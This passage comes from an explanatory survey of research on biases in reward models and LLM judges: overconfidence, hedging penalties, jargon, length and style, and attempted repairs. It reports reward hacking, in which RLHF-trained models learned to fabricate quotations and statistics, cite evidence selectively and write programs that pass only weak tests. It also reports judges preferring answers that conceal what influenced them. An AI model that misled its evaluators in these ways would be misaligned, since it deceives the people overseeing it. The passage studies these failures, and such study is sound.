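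Leng and colleagues then tested two fixes. In the first, they retrained the reward model to favour high confidence in responses that raters had chosen and low confidence in those that raters had rejected. In the second, they kept the reward model unchanged but adjusted its scores during training. They scored each response without its confidence statement and compared that score with a running average. A response that stated high confidence then received a bonus if its score was above average and a deduction if it was below.

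The table gives results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is in percentage points, and a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20.8 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 17.3 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| RLHF with confidence requests, original reward model | 22.2 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
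| The same with the retrained reward model | 12.1 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| The same with adjusted rewards | 4.6 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

In the third row, where training prompts asked for a confidence score, the model could earn reward by stating a high one, and its scores ended up carrying almost no information about which answers were right. Both repairs greatly reduced the calibration error, but neither made the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones than it had been before RLHF, so on these questions the gain came mostly from stating lower confidence overall. This ability did improve on some of the other five test sets. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, the calibration error was 55 points with the original reward model and still 40 with the retrained one.

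Neither repair uses the correct answers. The first ties confidence to what raters chose, and the second ties it to what the reward model scores highly. If raters like a justification with an invented ballot count, both repairs will teach the model to be confident about it.

### Jargon, vagueness and retraining

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied their double-rewriting method to five properties other than confidence: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each property they made 100 pairs, asked three people to judge every pair, and compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset from the AI company Skywork.

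For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, which is slightly worse than chance. For lists, they differed only about 15% of the time.

The vagueness result is the most relevant to the worry about confident justifications. The rewritten answers replaced a few specific claims with many broad ones. In the paper's example, a sentence about exercise reducing visceral fat and lowering the risk of diabetes becomes one saying that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". Reward models picked the vague versions far more often than people did, even though most of the questions were about research on language processing, where vagueness is plainly a fault. The researchers suggest that raters may have penalised broad statements less in the training data because they are hard to prove wrong. Another possible reason is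 that the vague versions make more claims, as the persuasion experiments found that people, too, respond to the number of claims.

On average, people mildly disliked the five features, while the reward models favored them. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the same pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as the amplification of subtle patterns in the training data. In the case of jargon, the reward model may instead have learned to reward the jargon itself because it often appears alongside qualities that raters might want, such as detail or expertise. Annotators of the training data leaned slightly towards jargon, but people liked it less when the rewriting had isolated it. If so, asking raters to be more careful would not help much, because their choices were reasonable. The reward model would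 need examples in which jargon appears without those qualities.

To fix this, the researchers added such examples. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They kept the original chosen response marked as better, then trained the reward models further on the new pairs mixed with some ordinary comparisons.

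The new examples reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had not been overrating those two features, and the new examples made the models underrate them. Average disagreement across all five features fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed.

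### Hedged answers and newer reward models

By 2026 developers had known about these problems for some time, so newer reward models might have been free of them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for these problems: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. One of the Skywork models ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench.

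The researchers used questions with known answers, from school mathematics to graduate-level subjects, and began each answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible grader should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

Reward models should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged than when it is stated directly, but all five preferred the direct version overall. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked Skywork model preferred the hedged version only 0.7% of the time. Only the Allen Institute model favored hedging on any question set, choosing the hedged version 63% of the time on one set of factual questions.

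The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked model chose the hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one just 26.5% of the time.

The newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points of accuracy, while the old OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4. The old model was often close to guessing and had less accuracy to lose, so the difference does not show that the problem has got worse. But the newer models' losses show that a high position on a leaderboard does not protect a model from the problem.

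The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On the graduate-level questions, the top-ranked model preferred the direct phrasing of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it had not. A human expert who dislikes needless hedging on easy questions would presumably tolerate more hedging on hard ones.

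### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues tried a repair that involves no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded the activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction p in the space of activations that roughly corresponds to hedging. For each new response with activations h, they took out the part that lies along this direction:

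$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here p has length 1. The model then computes the score from what is left.

The average penalty for hedging a correct answer dropped from 22.6 points to about zero, and results for the five models ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models still tended to score direct phrasing higher where they had ranked the answers correctly, and in most cases scored the hedge higher where they had not. The models seem to have had some sensitivity to their own uncertainty before the repair, masked by a general penalty for hedging.

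Results were less consistent when the researchers used labels of low, medium or high confidence, in a variant of the test by Leng and colleagues. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the direction for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the top-ranked model. The top-ranked model's preference for confident labels was partly justified, and removing the direction also removed the justified part. Removing half the direction avoided the loss but gave that model almost no improvement.

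The repair failed for some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were correct, or causing other harm. A preference for apparent evidence might be similarly hard to remove. Figures and names sometimes do indicate grounding, so a reward model may have no separate direction for those that don't.

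### Length corrections that overshoot

Developers have worked on length bias longer than on any other bias, and their work shows how a correction can go wrong. Fein and colleagues had a language model solve school mathematics problems, kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length for each problem, then padded the correct one from about 170 words to about 480. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct solution over the incorrect one.

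| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution padded | Padded, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Qwen) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Llama) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The OpenAssistant model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and favored long answers, so it looked accurate whenever the long answer was correct. Developers of the other four models had chosen their training data to remove that preference, but those models then gave correct answers lower scores for being long. This reduced the Allen Institute model's accuracy by 25 points.

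Removing a direction for length helped in both cases, but it barely improved the answers people would receive. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Overcorrecting could do real damage to justifications. A reward model trained to penalise confident wording may also penalise justified certainty, and penalising numbers would lower the score of the sparse Ellery justification as well as the fabricated one.

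### Automated searches for biases

All these studies began with a list of suspects. Several papers in 2026 had language models look for biases that nobody had listed.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for biases in the same Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The program shows a language model some responses with their rewards and asks what the high-scoring ones have in common. It tests each suggested feature by rewriting responses to add or remove it. It then keeps the features that raise the reward but that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates as undesirable, and asks for variations on them. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on new prompts.

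The strangest finding was that putting three spaces between words raised the reward for answers about politics. The most relevant finding came from questions about plausible events that never happened, where the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official or agency without a citation. Wang and colleagues then added specific invented details about the fictitious event, which raised the reward by 2.52 on average. That gap corresponds to the reward model choosing the invented version about 93% of the time, while the judge chose it 16% of the time.

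Some features that resemble evidence do not raise this reward model's scores. Across a broad mix of prompts, adding a link lowered the reward by 0.84. In answers about the model's own consciousness, technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology had no clear effect, so the preference for jargon in the earlier Skywork models may not extend to every subject or model generation.

A bias in the reward model does not always reach the language model. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and almost no responses start out with triple spaces. In one round of the search, triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41. At β = 0.05, that would increase its frequency from one response in a million to fewer than four in a thousand, and in practice training might never sample such a response to reinforce. Language models already produce invented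 quotations, so a bias toward those could reach the language model more easily.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They checked each explanation by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. They identified six likely biases from 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One is "polished prestige style", formal or technical wording that makes the same content seem more expert. Another is "assertive decisiveness", as when "you can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "you should expect around 70% accuracy".

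A third, "credibility through quantified uncertainty", conflicts with the idea that reward models penalise all doubt. In the paper's example, the response states "roughly 80–90% confidence" in its estimate. People judged human advisers similarly, accepting stated odds but penalising self-doubt. But a rewriting program made up the 80–90% figure, so this reward model rewarded the appearance of calibration.

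He and colleagues used the six biases to retrain reward models on counterfactual pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases.

*UNMASK* (2026) examines the data in RewardBench 2 and does not test any reward model. In one part of the benchmark that its designers meant to be neutral, longer responses had about twice the odds of being labeled "chosen". Researchers often call a repair to a reward model harmless because benchmark scores barely change, but this is weaker evidence than it seems if the benchmark shares some of the model's bias.

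### The shortage of tests for grounding

Researchers have cleanly varied confidence by adding a phrase or a number. Style is harder to isolate but still manageable. For instance, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with five features of style and format, including the number of characters and paragraphs, which a program can count.

Researchers have studied grounding much less. Wang and colleagues come closest with the invented details they added, but their test compares responses that contain a fabrication with responses that do not. The responses with fabrications also have more apparent evidence, and perhaps a firmer tone. The test shows that this reward model rewards apparent evidence even when it is false, but it doesn't show whether the model would reward true evidence of the same kind more.

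To find out, researchers would need pairs like the two Ellery justifications with 20 and 35 ballots, which match in length, tone and number of figures. On recent or obscure facts like these, a reward model would have no basis for scoring one version above the other. On facts that appeared often in its training data, it might do considerably better.

Reward models favor correct answers when they can determine which answers are correct. In the study by Fein and colleagues, the four newer models chose a short correct solution over an incorrect one 75% to 85% of the time. However, these were mathematics problems, where the question contains everything needed to check the answer.

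## When a language model grades the justification

A model judge that writes out its reasons should be easier to inspect than a reward model that returns only a number, but only if those reasons are the ones that led to its verdict.

### From prompt to verdict

Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots, uses a fairly typical judge. For each of 500 questions, the judge receives two answers, one from the chatbot being tested and one from an older model used as a fixed baseline. It writes its own answer, reasons through the comparison, and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It then judges the same pair in reverse order, because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the 1,000 verdicts into a score.

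In training, the verdict becomes the reward. For this purpose, some developers train a "generative reward model", which writes an assessment and then names a winner. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that developers usually train and test these models only on whether the verdict matches the raters' choice, without checking the reasons in the assessment.

### How judges weigh style against facts

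Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed the Arena-Hard-Auto prompt so that the judge also stated a preference on each of five criteria. They did not tell the judge how much each criterion should count. They measured how closely chatbots' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaging over four judges. The correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

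These figures don't prove that style decided the verdicts. A judge that favours an answer overall may give its style a higher score to match, much as people seem to form a general impression first and mark errors afterwards.

Edited answers are better evidence. The researchers altered the top-scoring chatbot's responses and measured how much its score fell. Changing one important fact in every response, for example from "always" to "never", lowered its score by 13%. Making the tone obnoxious and sarcastic lowered it by 96%, although the rewriting instructions said to leave the factual claims alone. The sarcasm edit was larger, since it affected the whole response rather than one statement, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for getting an important fact wrong in every response.

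Judges also penalise hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models graded job interview answers, and confident answers averaged 3.28 while hedged ones averaged 2.61. Every model tested scored the confident answers higher.

Better models have weaker biases of this kind. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.55 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. None of this evidence separates style from substance very cleanly, but a benchmark from August 2026 was built to do so.

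### Six hundred research ideas in fifteen versions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, introduced SciStyleBench, which tests how model judges grade research ideas. They took 600 papers from two machine learning conferences and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, produce 15 versions of each paper's idea:

- Three controls: the original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
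- Five versions with the same content in a different style: wordier, grander, overconfident, or with more stress on novelty or on usefulness.
- Three versions with different content: a hollow one without the substantive support, a flawed one with logical weaknesses, and an enriched one with more information.
- Four mixtures, including a "confident flaw", which states flawed reasoning with great certainty, and a hollow idea in visionary language.

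Judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues summarised the scores with three metrics.

The style bias index is the average absolute difference between a restyled version's score and the paraphrase's score, so lower is better. The published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both, but this cancels out. The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the more substantial version higher (enriched over plain, plain over hollow, or plain over flawed). The adversarial win rate is the share of conflicts between style and substance in which a substantial idea in plain language scored higher than a weak idea in persuasive language.

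No single metric is enough to evaluate a judge. A judge that gave every idea the same score would have a perfect style bias index of 0, but it would also score 0 on the other two metrics, because a tie counts as a failure. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, came close to this in one setting, with an index of 0.078 and a score of 0 on both of the other metrics.

Four general-purpose judges had an average style bias index of 0.566. They recognised the difference in substance in 0.504 of pairs, and the substantial idea won 0.554 of conflicts. That looks like coin-flipping, but the average hides enormous differences between judges. The table shows their results without any background literature, and with papers retrieved for each idea:

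| Judge | Substance recognised, no literature | With retrieved papers | Substantial idea wins, no literature | With retrieved papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, almost never put the better version first. Without it, the overall averages would be 0.62 and 0.70. The smallest model in the table did best, so size is a poor guide to performance here. It would be wrong to conclude from the headline figures that model judges can't recognise substance.

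On the style bias index, style affected clarity scores most (1.185), which may be partly legitimate because rewording an idea can make it clearer or more obscure. The effect on feasibility scores (0.702) is harder to justify, because the wording of an idea doesn't affect whether it would work.

The results are less useful than the design for studying confidence. Ji and colleagues report the overconfident version and the confident flaw only as part of larger groups. Changes of rhetoric or framing moved a version by an average of 1.94 places in the ranking, and the mixtures moved it by 3.69. These averages don't show direction, so the overconfident versions might have risen or fallen. A judge that spotted the error in a confident flaw should have ranked it much lower. The adversarial win rate is more informative, but it combines confident wording with other kinds of persuasive language.

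The benchmark also has no version with false facts, so it does not test whether judges notice invented evidence.

### Adding literature or a warning about style

Ji and colleagues tested whether background papers help a judge look past the wording. They gave the judges titles and abstracts, either of papers from the same field or of 50 papers retrieved for the particular idea. With the retrieved papers, the four judges' average style bias index fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but substance recognition also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44, and the adversarial win rate fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The scores became more alike overall, so the judges were less sensitive to both style and substance. Abstracts of related work can help a judge assess novelty, but they probably don't help much in checking whether a particular argument is coherent.

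A language model judge can check the evidence directly and still give the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that can use tools to inspect the results of a task. In one example, two judges confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly. One judge had also received a false note from a supposed expert. It deferred to the note and failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99.

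Warning the judges about style worked better than giving them literature. Ji and colleagues trained a small language model to read each idea first and send the judge a note identifying the style, how far it departed from neutral writing, and what to discount. With these notes, the four judges recognised substance in 75.9% of pairs, and the substantial idea won 89.9% of conflicts. The style bias index fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501, so the judges still reacted to style even though they were much better at recognising substance.

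Prompting the judges to consider style had little effect (0.551 and 0.571). Notes from a large general-purpose model raised the win rate to 0.853 but also raised the style bias index to 0.999, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

The trained module may have had an advantage in this test because it learned from rewrites like those in the benchmark. It may partly recognise how DeepSeek-V3 writes a hollow or flawed idea, so its value for text from other writers is still uncertain.

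### Assertive wording and the judge's explanation

If a judge model rewarded an assertive tone and its explanation mentioned this, a developer would know what to fix. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined whether judges' explanations attribute such verdicts to something else, such as precision.

Most of their tests used two summaries of the same document, written by the same language model, that said the same thing in different words. Two people checked 100 of these pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties while the other judged 92. The researchers then rewrote one summary to sound more assertive without changing its facts, and collected verdicts from five small open models under three procedures.

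In the direct procedure, the judge gave a verdict and explained it in two to four sentences. In the criteria procedure, the judge was instructed to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the evidence-first procedure, the judge wrote notes on those four criteria and quoted the passage each note was based on, without giving a verdict. It then had to score the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determined the winner.

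The ranges in the table cover the five judges. The middle column shows the share of the total change in verdicts that went towards the assertive summary, and the last column shows how many explanations used language that fitted the assertive rewriting.

| Procedure | Rise in verdicts for the assertive summary | Share of all change in verdicts | Explanations that fitted the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
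| Direct | 4 to 11 points | 35–65% | 48–67% |
| Criteria | 8 to 14 points | 90–96% | 50–70% |
| Evidence first | 0 to 2 points | 0–15% | 18–26% |

The effect was modest on verdicts but large on explanations. A developer who read those explanations could easily conclude that the assertive summary had better content.

The criteria made matters worse. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a judge can reward an assertive tone through its scores for qualities such as fluency. Developers often add criteria to make judging stricter, but this result suggests that a list of general qualities can make it less strict. Specific criteria, such as whether a forecast gives a base rate, might not have this problem.

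The evidence-first procedure looks like a clear improvement, but when the summaries had no labels, its judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while the direct judges never did. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie is also hard to influence. The test does not establish whether these judges would pick the better summary when there was one. The researchers also report no margins of error, and all five judges were small models that were already old when the study appeared.

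Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and others in which model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. That would support the claim that graders amplify human preferences, although other experiments have found that people penalise some kinds of hedging.

Quoting evidence helped here partly because the judge had the source document. A judge without one could only quote a justification's own claims.

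### Answers that conceal an influence

A judge may also favour a justification that leaves out what led the model to its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was B. They kept the cases in which the cue changed the model's answer. They then sampled each model repeatedly to get pairs of responses with the same answer, one that acknowledged the cue's influence and one that did not mention the cue.

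The researchers had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they prompted GPT-4o to act as one. GPT-4o rated each response separately, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how well the response followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that concealed the cue scored higher in 63% of pairs from a Gemini model and 71% of pairs from a Qwen model.

One of the paper's examples is a question about which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The candid response says the Mississippian culture seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice, and answers "Hohokam". It gets a 0. The other response, which simply and falsely asserts that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders, gets a 9.

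Some of this preference has innocent explanations. The candid response argues for one answer and then gives another, which looks like a mistake to a grader checking for a coherent argument. It also sounds unsure. Some of the cues came with an instruction not to be biased by them, so admitting their influence meant admitting to disobedience. However, GPT-4o still preferred concealment for two cues without that instruction. Whatever the reason, training on these ratings would favour a made-up factual argument over an accurate account of where the answer came from.

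### Teaching judges to give the right reasons

If a verdict can be right for bad reasons, developers could train judges on the reasons as well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate, concrete points. A judge then listed its reasons before giving its verdict, and another model matched them to the human points, using each reason at most once. "Rationale consistency" is the average share of the human points the judge recovered.

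In one example, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the expert preferred, but o3's justification included three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini's included none. o3 noted that some of the other response's advertisements ran to 110 or 120 characters and that they never named the product. o3-mini praised the winning response for its emojis and for a heading that said "Under 100 Characters", which it accepted as proof without checking the length.

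The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points the human annotators made. The score is low partly because a judge gets no credit for a good reason that the annotators didn't mention.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplied two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The verdict score is 1 if the judge picks the human choice and 0 otherwise. The reasons score is higher when the judge's list covers more of the human points and puts them near the top. The two scores are multiplied, so a right verdict with no matching reasons gets a total of 0. When the researchers added the scores instead, the judge's reasons contradicted its verdict 16.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied them.

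They compared this with ordinary training on verdicts alone. The table shows the effect on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Human points recovered | Reasons citing specific evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 93.6% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 45.4% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 98.7% |

Ordinary training more than halved the share of reasons that cited specific evidence. The judge instead made vague remarks that sounded professional, such as saying that code "has a logical error" without locating it, and generic ones, such as calling a response more detailed. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of faulty reasons, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, then fell to 0.05% when reasons counted towards the reward.

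The judge's reasons are themselves justifications, and a reward that ignored their grounding made them less grounded. Agreement with human verdicts rose almost identically under both rewards during training, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have missed the change. On JudgeBench, a separate test of difficult judgments, the judge trained on reasons was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the judge trained on verdicts.

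Lai and colleagues found a similar problem using a different measure, which they call spurious correctness. It is the share of correct verdicts whose explanation misses the main reason for the preference. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, were right about equally often (74.7% and 74.1%). But RRM-32B's explanation missed the main reason in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B and 12% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it also wrote the reference explanations and graded the answers.

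Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its rate of spurious correctness (right verdicts with wrong explanations) from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align, which gives a reward only when both the verdict and the explanation are right, lowered it to 29.2%. Verdict-only training hardly changed the rate for an 8-billion-parameter model, so it does not always make the problem worse.

R-Align has a weakness that matters for grounding. Human explanations are scarce, so for most of the training data, Gemini received the raters' choice and wrote reasons to support it. When raters had chosen badly, Gemini still wrote reasons for their choice, and the judge learned from them.

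### Effects on the models that judges train

A judge that gives better reasons should also be harder for another model to exploit. Lai and colleagues tested this by using different judges to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With RRM-32B as the judge, the reward rose steadily while the model's performance on other benchmarks fell, which is reward hacking. The model's performance improved when the judge was Qwen3-14B, which had scored no better than RRM-32B on standard tests of verdicts.

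Across seven judges, the share of HelpSteer3 verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's average performance, while verdict accuracy alone correlated at 0.37. Seven judges is a small sample, but the difference is large.

The average performance in that comparison conceals something important. Lai and colleagues used eight benchmarks. Five of them, in mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions, have answers that a program can check. The other three cover general conversation and rely on a model judge. Averaging the two groups separately gives a different picture:

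| Judge used in training | Five checkable benchmarks | Three benchmarks graded by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B without extra training | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B trained with R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 |

All the large gains are on benchmarks graded by another language model. Some of that improvement is surely real, since the starting model was already strong at mathematics and had more to learn about conversation. But those graders may favor the same kinds of answers as the training judge, and the scores can't distinguish better answers from answers that model judges tend to score highly.

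The same doubt applies to the results of Wang and colleagues, whose creative-writing scores also came from a model judge. Their improved judge raised a model's creative-writing score on the second version of Arena-Hard to 69.1, compared with 62.0 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error.

On the checkable benchmarks, the model's score fell 2.0 points after training with the verdict-only judge and 0.8 points after training with the R-Align judge. Better reasons from the judge reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

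## Effects of training on honesty and calibration

A grader's preference for polished writing does harm only if the models trained on its scores learn to favor polish too. To test this, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training and determine whether its justifications became better or only more convincing.

### Approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, using two tasks with known answers.

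In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on example arguments, then applied RLHF with one of two reward models. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers, and the task-specific one on people's verdicts on arguments about passages like these.

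In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average). The training reward required passing only the two easiest. The researchers chose this reward to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per argument, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

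| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

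Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the increase in errors. The increase also wasn't driven by a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF.

The researchers also trained models by rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less. But this reward did not directly encourage good explanations, which were generally unconvincing on the reading task, where evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

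### Better-made false evidence

In the reading task, the model already invented evidence before RLHF, though evaluators sometimes found it nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence fit the argument.

One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. After RLHF, it defended the same answer with apparent quotations from the passage that included named researchers, dates and dollar figures. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

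Some of the evidence the model cited was real but selective. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. The model wrongly chose aliens both before and after RLHF, quoting the story each time. An evaluator rejected the earlier quotation as irrelevant but accepted the later ones as "the evidence needed". Checking that a quotation appears in the source would not expose this kind of error.

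The arguments also became more consistent. The earlier model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, so readers could tell something was wrong.

RLHF changed the programs in a similar way. Incorrect programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, while some written afterward passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one pair, the later program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%, but the evaluator accepted only the later one.

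In all these cases, RLHF improved whatever the evaluator could see. In the reading arguments, apparent evidence and coherence increased more than boldness of tone.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2025) reviewed the code and found two serious problems with the reading task.

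The training software cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model also received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story, so it could not check quotations or determine which answer was right.

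The model could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the reward could only improve the model's skill at arguing for an arbitrary letter. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the original training, their model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then repaired the set-up for the general reward by giving both models the whole story. This required a newer Llama model that could handle long texts, and they also had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

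A further run complicates the explanation. The researchers kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the passages again and hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so these two faults alone evidently did not cause the original decline. The researchers counted no reward hacking in this run because they had defined it as rising reward with falling accuracy. But a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, and only human evaluators could show whether this one did.

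Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model had not seen the stories either. In the programming task, they found that the software had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code. They did not run a repaired version of the task.

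Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. They added that training software often shortens inputs, and that they had never instructed or trained the model to deceive.

The reply is only partly convincing, because even a hurried reader who has the passage can do some checking, which is impossible for a reward model without it. The original paper also describes its method as standard and does not mention that the passages were cut.

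It remains true that people with the source in front of them approved more wrong answers after RLHF, but the likely cause has changed. The reading experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF but good evidence about rewards assigned without access to the source. Such a reward can teach only persuasiveness, unless the grader already knows the facts.

The programming result depends less on this dispute. The reward in that case was based on running the programs, but with too few tests, and the model learned to pass the kind of test people write.

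### Lying, indifference and honest error

A false justification can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a model has the Ellery ballot records, which show 2 strikes in 20 ballots.

- It lies if it registers the figure correctly and writes a different one to mislead the reader.
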